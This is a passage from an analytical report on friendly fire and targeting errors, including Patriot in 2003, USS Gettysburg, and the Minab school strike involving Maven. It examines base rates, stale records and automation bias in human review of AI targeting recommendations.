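The Patriot batteries also did the job the Army had sent them to do, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles killed anyone or did any damage. In a third friendly-fire incident, the pilot of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system.

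### Why most alarms can be false

In 2003, Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in 30 days, during which Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. The Board gives the ratio of flights to engagements as 4,000 to 1, although it is closer to 4,600 to 1. This ratio does not count radar tracks. One flight can appear on many batteries' radars, and the Board thought the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

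Such a low base rate, the share of observed objects that are in fact hostile, makes even very accurate software unreliable when it raises an alarm. Let $r$ be the number of friendly tracks for each hostile one, $f$ the share of friendly tracks that the software wrongly calls hostile, and $d$ the share of hostile tracks that it detects. The share of alarms that are really friendly aircraft is then:

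$$\frac{rf}{rf+d}$$

Suppose that an air-defence battery sees 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, and that its software detects every hostile track and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of friendly tracks for hostile ones. The software will raise four false alarms for each correct one, so if the crew fires at every alarm, four out of five of its targets will be friendly aircraft.

The same software behaves very differently when the enemy attacks in strength:

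| Friendly tracks per hostile track | False alarms per correct alarm | Share of alarms that are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4 | 80% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

An army could therefore find its software almost perfect in a simulated mass attack, then see the same software fail in a quieter war. This fits the Board's complaint that Patriot's software and protocols were poorly suited to conditions in Iraq.

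IFF faults can easily produce a false-alarm rate of this size. Suppose that 1 per cent of friendly aircraft fly a path that looks like a missile's, and that the software raises an alarm only if the aircraft also fails to answer IFF. If IFF fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the flight path, the false-alarm rate is 0.01 per cent, or 0.4 false alarms for each correct one. If IFF fails 10 per cent of the time, the rate is 0.1 per cent, or four false alarms for each correct one. These failure rates are invented, but the Board found that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" in Iraq.

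In the earlier example of the battery with two interceptors, shooting down a friend was nine times as bad as letting the attacker through, so a shot was worthwhile only if the track was more than 90 per cent likely to be hostile. If friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones by 4,000 to 1, even software that detects every attacker must mistake fewer than one in 36,000 friendly tracks for hostile to meet that threshold.

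The same calculation applies to people. An officer who mistakes one friendly track in a thousand for an enemy will raise four false alarms for each correct one, just like the software. People reduce the risk only if they catch the software's mistakes, and to do that they usually need information the software did not use. If a crew rejects nine out of ten false alarms and accepts every correct one, the share of shots aimed at friends falls from 80 to 29 per cent. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little such information, so their approval removed little of the risk.

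Knowing the base rate of enemy targets is useful. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and longtime critic of Patriot, pointed out that the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane (Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). He is right about aeroplanes, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were firing at a missile, so a ban on shooting at aeroplanes would not have stopped them. They would have needed to know how rare such missiles were. Engineers could also have set the software to require stronger evidence before labelling a track hostile in a war with few enemy missiles. A low base rate is therefore a reason to adjust the criteria before each campaign, but only sometimes a reason to have a person decide instead.

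### When a ship's captain decided

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Within about a minute, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier.

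The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. All the aircrew survived, partly because they saw the missiles turn towards them.

The captain, not an automatic mode, decided to fire. On the ship, the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. Citing the Navy's investigation, Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that many sources of information had failed by then. Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down from about six until just after nine that evening. IFF, the system that identifies friendly aircraft, had broken down repeatedly over the preceding weeks. People on the Gettysburg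 believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Most importantly, the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, so when the fault kept a jet from responding, its silence looked like evidence of an enemy. The Navy later found that the IFF problem was partly a software flaw that affected other ships too, and it has spent over $55 million correcting such faults in the Aegis combat system.

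The Navy's investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), and wrong given all the information available to him. In their view, he was not in the same position as the Tornado crew. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The Navy relieved him of command the following month.

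The investigators placed much of the blame on the people around him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the crew also relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology. The Army had taught Patriot crews to do something similar.

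At 11:25 p.m. by the Navy's clock, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly markings on a track that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

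The Gettysburg incident is the clearest evidence against the workshop's belief that an experienced commander will notice the error, but it is weaker evidence for automatic fire. An automatic mode would have relied on the same faulty IFF and data link, and could have fired sooner. It might also not have fired on the jets, if someone had set a minimum speed or a protected corridor for returning aircraft.

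### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a later Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at them.

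If that is right, a human pilot made the final decision three times, with no known involvement of AI. But the evidence is much weaker than for the Gettysburg. The Journal relied on unnamed people who knew the first findings, and Reuters could not confirm its account (Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*). Kuwait opened its own investigation (Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*), but neither Kuwait nor the United States appears to have published its findings. The Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, does list the losses as friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

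It is also unclear what the pilot knew. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a claim from the Journal's sources that Kuwaiti forces, on high alert, declared the jets hostile as soon as they appeared on radar. If so, someone else had misidentified the jets before the pilot fired, much as the Patriot software made the misidentification for its crew. It is unknown whether the F-15Es were answering IFF queries. A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV found the incident perplexing because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft and a silent transponder alone does not justify an attack.

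A fighter pilot might have been able to look at the target, which a Patriot crew cannot do. If the pilot could have looked and did not, the case would be strong evidence against the idea that a human will catch the error. If the pilot fired from a distance on a controller's word, it would be better evidence about the controllers. Until Kuwait or the United States publishes how far away the jets were and what the pilot was told, the case shows little more than that people can make this mistake without AI.

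### When a hostile drone gets through

Friendly troops also die when nobody fires at a real attacker. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. US officials told reporters in the first days that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Later press accounts suggested that the base never detected the attacking drone. If the first version is right, the defenders made the opposite error to the Gettysburg's by taking an enemy drone for a friendly one.

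The day before the F-15Es crashed, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. "None of the sensors picked it up," a person familiar with the Army's investigation told The Washington Post, according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). The soldiers had left their bunkers after an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier (The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026)). Because the drone went undetected, this was not a case of mistaken identity, and neither a person nor a machine could have decided to shoot at it.

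Before the attack on Port Shuaiba, commanders had moved the headquarters to the commercial port there, and survivors said the commanders had ignored warnings that it was poorly defended. The Army's review rejected that criticism and recommended no discipline. Six of the 23 American deaths that the Pentagon had counted in the war by December 2026 came from this attack, and none came from the friendly fire over Kuwait. An army that looked only at who decides to fire would miss the earlier decisions that probably led to the most losses.

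An enemy drone got through at Tower 22, and the USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet. A crew that demands more evidence before firing will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but let through more attackers. Whether that saves friendly lives overall depends on what share of approaching aircraft are hostile.

Suppose two crew die each time a friendly aircraft is wrongly fired on, and each attacker that gets through kills six people. A cautious rule misidentifies 0.02 per cent of friendly tracks as hostile and misses one attacker in ten. A quick rule misidentifies 0.1 per cent but misses no attackers. The table gives the expected deaths on the defenders' side.

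| | Quick rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 friendly tracks, 1 attacker | 8 | 2.2 |
| 100 friendly tracks, 50 attackers | 0.2 | 30 |

The cautious rule saves nearly six lives in the first case but loses about thirty in the second. The figures are invented, but they show how a machine set to fire quickly could be the worse choice one week and the better one the next. The result is also a reason to view the Kuwaiti shootdown with some understanding, because a force that has just seen a drone kill six soldiers will tend to move towards the quick rule, even though the sky may still be full of friendly aircraft.

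### Why the cases cannot settle the question

The cases do not divide neatly into machine errors and human errors.

| Case | What the machine reported | Who decided to fire | Time available | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | The Patriot crew | About a minute | Working IFF, a good link to headquarters |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Apparently a ballistic missile | Unclear from the public summary | Not in the summary | Reliable IFF, a shared picture of the air |
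| Super Hornets, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | The ship's captain | Enough, according to the Navy | Reliable IFF and data link, knowledge that both had faults |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Unclear | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Unclear | No published findings |

If both Patriot shootdowns count as machine errors, machine errors destroyed two aircraft and killed three people, while human errors destroyed four aircraft and killed nobody. If the Tornado counts as a human error because the Patriot crew fired, human errors destroyed five aircraft and killed two people, while machine errors destroyed at most one aircraft and killed at most one pilot. Either side of the argument could therefore choose the count that supports it. The difference in deaths is also partly due to luck, since the crews of the four jets lost in 2024 and 2026 all ejected in time.

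A fair comparison needs error rates, which can't be calculated without counting correct decisions. The Board counted Patriot's nine engagements of real missiles, but its public summary does not say how often a battery correctly held fire or how many false alarms crews rejected. The two shootdowns amount to one error in about 20,000 friendly flights or one in a million or more radar observations, depending on which total is used. No similar figure is available for people.

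Even with a reliable count of flights, two shootdowns are too few to give a precise rate. If shootdowns happen at random, standard statistical methods give a range of about 0.24 to 7.2 for the true average number in a war like that of 2003, or between one friendly aircraft shot down per 170,000 flights and one per 5,700. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new system shoots down fewer than one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, an army would need about 60,000 friendly flights in a row without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in that war.

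Near misses would provide more events, but armed forces seldom publicise them. The first US statement on the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down. The public officially learned that a missile had narrowly missed a second jet, and that the ship had targeted a third, when the Navy released its investigation almost a year later. A computer log may be more likely to contain a near miss than people are to report their own, which would make people look safer than they are.

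Armies also use automatic modes mainly against fast missiles and mass attacks, so people and machines face different targets. The automatic mode could therefore have made fewer mistakes because it had easier targets, or more because it had less time.

To compare them fairly, an army would need to record the following for every track, including the many at which nobody fired:

- the label the software gave, and the data behind it
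- whether IFF and the data links were working
- the operating mode, what the operator decided, and how long it took
- what the object turned out to be, according to flight logs, wreckage or later intelligence

An army could run an automatic mode silently beside a human crew. The crew decides as usual, while the computer records what it would have done with the same track at the same moment. Both therefore face equally difficult work, and investigators would only have to compare the cases where the two disagree. If the crew and the computer disagree on 40 out of 10,000 tracks, the army can check those 40 closely, count who was right, and weigh a friend shot down against an attacker let through. Errors that both make would still need a separate check, and they matter a great deal if both rely on the same broken IFF system.

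Exercises could supply much of this data without risk to anyone, since the organisers know which aircraft are friendly. They would not reproduce the fear and fatigue of the Gettysburg's crew, so they would probably overstate human performance more than software performance. But they can reveal faults before combat. The Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003, and could not understand why this had never led to a lasting fix.

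## How bad or missing data lead to a wrong recommendation

The crews that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024 had wrong or incomplete information. The Istanbul workshop warned that bad data could also mislead software, but did not explain how. Different kinds of bad data need different checks, because a check that catches a seven-year-old database entry will not catch an inflatable tank used as a decoy.

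In the best-documented recent case, missiles killed civilians when they destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. US records still listed the school as a military site. The same kind of mistake could lead an army to shell its own soldiers.

### Stale records

A stale record is a database entry that was once correct but no longer is. Suppose a friendly platoon reports its position south of a river, then crosses during the night under radio silence. In the morning, the planning software still shows the platoon on the south bank. When a drone spots soldiers on the north bank, the software recommends shelling them because its data show no friendly troops there.

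A recommendation based on old data can still come with high confidence, because an entry from seven years ago counts for as much as yesterday's unless a programmer has made the score fall as entries age.

Errors build up even when sites seldom change. If a share $c$ of sites changes use each year and nobody updates the records, the share of $n$-year-old records that are wrong is:

$$1-(1-c)^n$$

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of sites change use each year. After seven years, about 3.4 per cent of the records would be wrong, or about 34 in a list of 1,000 targets. The table also covers records of other ages and a faster rate of change.

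| Age of the records | Wrong records per 1,000 if 0.5% of sites change each year | Wrong records per 1,000 if 2% change each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 20 |
| 7 years | 34 | 132 |
| 20 years | 95 | 332 |

These rates are invented, and a site that has changed may still be military, such as a barracks that has become a depot. But some real target records are this old. In the mid-2010s, some US data on Syria dated back 10 or 20 years, according to a former senior intelligence official in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The records were old because Syria had been a low priority, and US forces had little experience there to help them correct the errors.

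### Missing reports read as absence

A headquarters map shows what somebody has reported. A valley may look empty on the map because a patrol searched it and found nobody, or because the patrol never arrived.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that enemy troops are in a valley, and that a patrol searching it would find them nine times out of ten. If the patrol searches and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If the patrol never arrived, the chance is still 30 per cent. Software that records both cases as a blank will treat the unsearched valley as safe and may recommend sending a supply convoy through it. It will give no warning, because no entry is marked as doubtful.

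A programmer can keep software from confusing "searched, nothing found" with "not searched" by storing them as separate entries. The problem is harder to fix when a sensor is working but can't detect the object. For example, an undetected drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba shortly after an all clear. No alarm sounded before it hit, The Straits Times reports. AI had no known part in the incident.

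Whatever prompted the all clear, the radar screen would have looked the same whether the sky was empty or the radar had missed a drone. Soldiers at the port also said they had seen prewar intelligence that put their location on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. If so, an empty screen was weaker evidence of safety there than at a base Iran had no plans to attack.

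No-strike lists, which record the places that forces must not attack, have a similar weakness. A planner who finds no school on the list for an area can't tell from the list whether the area has no school or whether nobody has added it.

### Wrong labels

Some labels are wrong from the start rather than out of date. In 2021, US analysts mistook an aid worker's car in Kabul for a threat, and the drone strike that followed killed ten civilians. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, among other things, because once the analysts suspected the driver, they took his ordinary errands as further evidence against him.

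Software can also learn wrong labels from the people who label its training pictures. If they mistook a type of water tanker for a rocket launcher, the software will learn to label that type of tanker as a launcher. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the same people labelled the test pictures, because the software's answers will match theirs. A developer could then report 95 per cent accuracy even though the software misidentifies these tankers.

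Combining several sources can make a wrong label look better supported. Suppose a program starts with even odds on whether a building is military or civilian. It receives three reports, each ten times as likely if the building is military as if it is civilian. If the reports are independent, the odds become 1,000 to 1. But if all three reports copied the label from one database, they amount to one report, and the odds are 10 to 1. A program that counts it three times raises its confidence from 91 to 99.9 per cent without any new evidence.

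### Conditions unlike the training data

Even when its training images are correctly labelled, a system can misidentify objects if the battlefield looks different from those images. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent.

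In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence rating was 90 per cent. A commander who believed that rating would expect 10 wrong identifications in every 100, when about 75 would be wrong. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the results, blamed the wrong training data and not the algorithm.

Both results are too old to show how accurate current software is. Better software may reduce the problem, but in *Known Unknowns*, a 2021 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Arthur Holland Michel argued that battlefields will always vary more than the limited data developers use to build and test a system. That is a reason to expect the problem to persist.

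The excessive confidence comes partly from the way many of these programs calculate it. The program gives each category $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a program can label objects only as tanks, trucks or rocket launchers, and its camera is pointed at a combine harvester. It might give "tank" a score of 4 and the other two labels 1 each. The formula turns these scores into 91 per cent confidence that the harvester is a tank, but the number means only that the picture fits "tank" much better than "truck" or "launcher". Developers can add a category for unknown objects or a separate check for unfamiliar pictures, but they can test these only on objects they have thought of.

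### Deliberate deception

Unlike bad weather, an enemy can learn what fools the software and do more of it. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

Decoys cause the opposite error. Suppose an enemy deploys 20 real rocket launchers and 80 good copies, and the software identifies 95 per cent of each as launchers. It will recommend 95 targets, of which 76 are decoys. Requiring a higher score would not help much, because a good copy has the features the software uses to identify launchers. A second kind of sensor, such as one that detects heat, might help because a wooden copy has no warm engine, but the enemy could put a heater in it.

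A developer can't estimate the error rate from earlier tests either, because the 80 decoys may not have existed then. The enemy may have designed them after learning how the software works.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. An Amnesty International analysis, cited by Military Times, found that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school had its own entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to Bloomberg's September investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school had a website and posted on social media.

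Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. When the war began, the staff started sending the children home. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, reports that many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first call and the strike. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school at about a quarter past eleven. A surviving teacher said the second came less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said it struck where staff had gathered some of the children for protection.

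Estimates of the number of dead differ.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, speaking to The New York Times in March | At least 175 | Not given separately |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most |
| The prosecutor of Minab County, in April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, in September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, in October | At least 157, all identified by name | 123 |

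The figures near 157 are the most reliable. Airwars identified people one by one from many sources, and the prosecutor was correcting an official Iranian toll down from 168. Early counts were difficult because about 40 per cent of the bodies were at first unidentifiable, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman. Human Rights Watch (2026) could not safely speak to witnesses or families during Iran's internet shutdown.

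### How the site stayed on the target list

Most public information about the US side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. By their account, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and nobody corrected the database entry.

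In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, and US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. The site was entered in the Maven Smart System as an IRGC facility, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day.

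People still reviewed the proposals. Review usually passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and officials said confidence in the site's classification as military remained high throughout. Each reviewer could have taken earlier reviewers' agreement as further evidence, although all of them relied on the same entry.

The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies, though it isn't clear why. Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people who know its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from what its contract specifies. Staff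 may therefore have been relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian harm prevention teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not compulsory, and officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

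A New York Times report, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, found that the officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite images in which no school was visible. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, commercial images already showed the wall and the playground. The officials' imagery may have been older or less sharp than the report suggests, or it may have shown the changes without anyone recognising what they meant. In the latter case, newer images alone might not have prevented the strike on the school.

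### What is established

The satellite images and the school's public presence show that the site had been a school for years, independently of anything officials have said. The evidence that the US attacked it is also strong. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, and an Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school.

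In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded from 73 interviews, satellite images, photos and videos that the school building itself was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the US had failed to update its information or confirm that the building was military. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission called this failure more than "mere negligence". The mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The White House dismissed the report, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

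There is much less public evidence for the 2019 remark, what the staff expected of Maven, and how the reviews went. Some of the officials took part in the Pentagon's own inquiry, so they could have known about these things, but outsiders cannot check their accounts against the documents. The inquiry was still unpublished in October, and Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

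No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school and attacked it by itself. David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision, but this was his own assessment (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had maintained the outdated data.

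If these accounts are right, Central Command did roughly what the Istanbul workshop recommended, with software proposing the target and people deciding. As in the Tornado case, their approval gave little protection because they relied on the same wrong information as the software.

### People misled by the same records

One objection is that AI matters little here, since a human staff with the same database would have made the same mistake. A human staff made such a mistake on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese citizens.

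In July 1999, CIA director George Tenet explained to Congress how the United States had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. Its officers had a street address but no reliable coordinates, so they estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets and mistakenly identified the embassy as the target. Reviewers then checked the target against databases of places to avoid. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but the databases still listed the old address, so the reviewers didn't catch the mistake.

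The bombing therefore combined a wrong label, an outdated record and a missing entry that reviewers took as evidence of absence, all without AI. China has never accepted the American explanation. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and told colleagues before the attack, but it went ahead. If the officials are right, the analyst's remark about Minab was another correct warning that failed to reach the people who needed it.

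The embassy bombing in Belgrade shows that taking AI out of targeting would not solve the data problem. AI still makes a difference, because software greatly increases the number of records a force can act on in a day. According to Tenet, the embassy was the only target the CIA nominated in that war.

In the earlier illustration, 34 records in a list of 1,000 are wrong. A force that attacks all 1,000 targets in a day makes 34 mistakes before it can learn from any of them. A force that attacks 50 a day would make only one or two mistakes on the first day, and could then stop and check the remaining 950 records. If it learned nothing, it would make the same 34 mistakes over 20 days. After Minab, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, but by then the opening attack was well under way.

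Software can also help check targets. In 1999, someone would have had to compare the target with a current list of embassies by hand. A program could now compare a thousand targets with a public map in minutes, if someone has set it up to do so and the map is correct.

### Linking the databases

The official US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often enter its data by hand. It holds the no-strike lists as well as the target lists. In 2020 the GAO described it as "unable to meet current needs". A partly automated replacement, MARS, is in use alongside it but is years behind schedule, and MIDB is still the authority under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026. At least two systems in which analysts comment on satellite images have historically not been connected to MIDB.

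A connection could have put the 2019 remark beside the entry for the Minab site, but somebody would still have had to read it, decide whether it was right and change the classification. A stricter rule would take a site off the target lists as soon as an analyst questions its use, and keep it off until another named analyst has resolved the question. At Minab, this would have removed one target out of more than 1,000. But careless remarks would also remove real targets, and if one of those was urgent, removing it could lead to friendly deaths.

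Linking databases can't provide information that nobody has collected. From 2017, when relations between Washington and Pyongyang deteriorated, US intelligence staff used new satellite images and other sources to update outdated records on several thousand targets in North Korea. Updating the critical information took more than a year. No staff could do the same in the last days before an attack, so governments have to keep records current for countries they may never fight.

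### Vetting the targets

Target vetting is a separate check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is, and the Minab record needed such a review. The process is optional under US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that omitting it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the optional process (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).

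There is a good case for compulsory vetting of buildings that planners have had on file for years, since attacks on them can usually wait. Finding enough people to do the vetting is harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

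Vetting also has to use separate evidence, such as a recent image, a local source or at least the school's own website.

### Showing the age of a record

Displaying the age of each record would take less work than either of these changes, but the designers have to choose the right date. If staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, a "last reviewed" field could have shown a reassuringly recent date. It would be more useful to show the dates of the latest image and the latest evidence of how the building is used, and neither date should change when someone opens and saves the record.

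Software could also use the age of each record in its calculation. In the illustration with a 0.5 per cent rate of change, a one-year age limit would reduce the number of wrong records in a list of 1,000 from 34 to 5. But if most records for a country are older than the limit, nearly every target will carry a warning, and staff will learn to ignore the warnings.

Reports of friendly troops' positions often go out of date within minutes. Planning software could draw a circle around a platoon's last reported position and let it grow until the platoon reports again. At a walking speed of 4 km an hour, the circle has a radius of 2 km after half an hour. Such a circle would have protected the platoon that crossed the river during the night. After eight hours, however, the radius is 32 km, and a commander who never fires into such a circle may be unable to fire at all. The circle at least shows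 the commander that the platoon's position is unknown, while the old marker would have made it look certain.

### Letting AI check the data

Central Command has put much of its effort into automated checks. After the strike, it worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

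Such a check can save a lot of time even if it is far from perfect. If it flags 90 per cent of the 34 wrong records and 5 per cent of the 966 sound ones, analysts have to look at about 79 records, of which 31 are wrong. At half an hour each, this takes about 40 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. Three wrong records remain, and each is now more dangerous because it has passed a check that people may trust.

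The invented figure of 90 per cent assumes the program has newer sources to check the records against. Public sources would probably have exposed the Minab error, since the school had a website. They are less useful for a village with little online presence, where the program may again take missing information to mean that no civilians are there. An enemy who knows about the check could also register a barracks as a school, so a person has to look at the flagged sites before anyone removes them from the list or puts them back.

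Maven also can't correct MIDB, the official database. If an analyst rejects a target in Maven but nobody changes its MIDB entry, MIDB will still list the building as a naval facility, and another staff may propose it as a target again in its next plan.

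## Whether a commander will notice that the machine is wrong

Automated checks on target records catch only the kinds of error they were built to find. The rest reach whoever makes the final decision, and the Istanbul workshop assumed that an experienced commander would notice them. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on soldiers, officer cadets and the general public. People catch some of the machine's errors, but they also reject sound advice. Their review helps most when they know or can see something the machine got wrong.

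### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An officer reviews them all and catches 80 per cent of the errors, which leaves 10. She also wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the 950 good recommendations, which adds about 28 mistakes. The total is about 38, so her review reduces the number of mistakes. If she catches only 20 per cent of the errors, 40 remain and the total is about 68, which is more than the 50 the machine would have made alone.

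At that rate of wrong rejections, she has to catch more than 57 per cent of the errors to improve on the machine.

This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. On a list of buildings to attack, rejecting a good target usually only delays an attack, while accepting a wrong one may kill friendly troops or civilians. If accepting a wrong target is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a good one, even the officer who catches 20 per cent does more good than harm. For a ship under missile attack, rejecting a good target may be the worse mistake.

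### How often people follow wrong advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task is reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

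People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers. If hardly anyone switched after the adviser agreed with them, people switched in nearly half of the disagreements. In another experiment, described in the Houston Herald, people reversed their first identification of a target about 58 per cent of the time when an AI disagreed. Text on a basic screen influenced them too, so the effect didn't require a lifelike robot.

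The people in the aircraft survey had good reason to doubt themselves, so these rates do not necessarily show excessive trust. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and the whole aircraft in view, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is close to guessing loses little by taking advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

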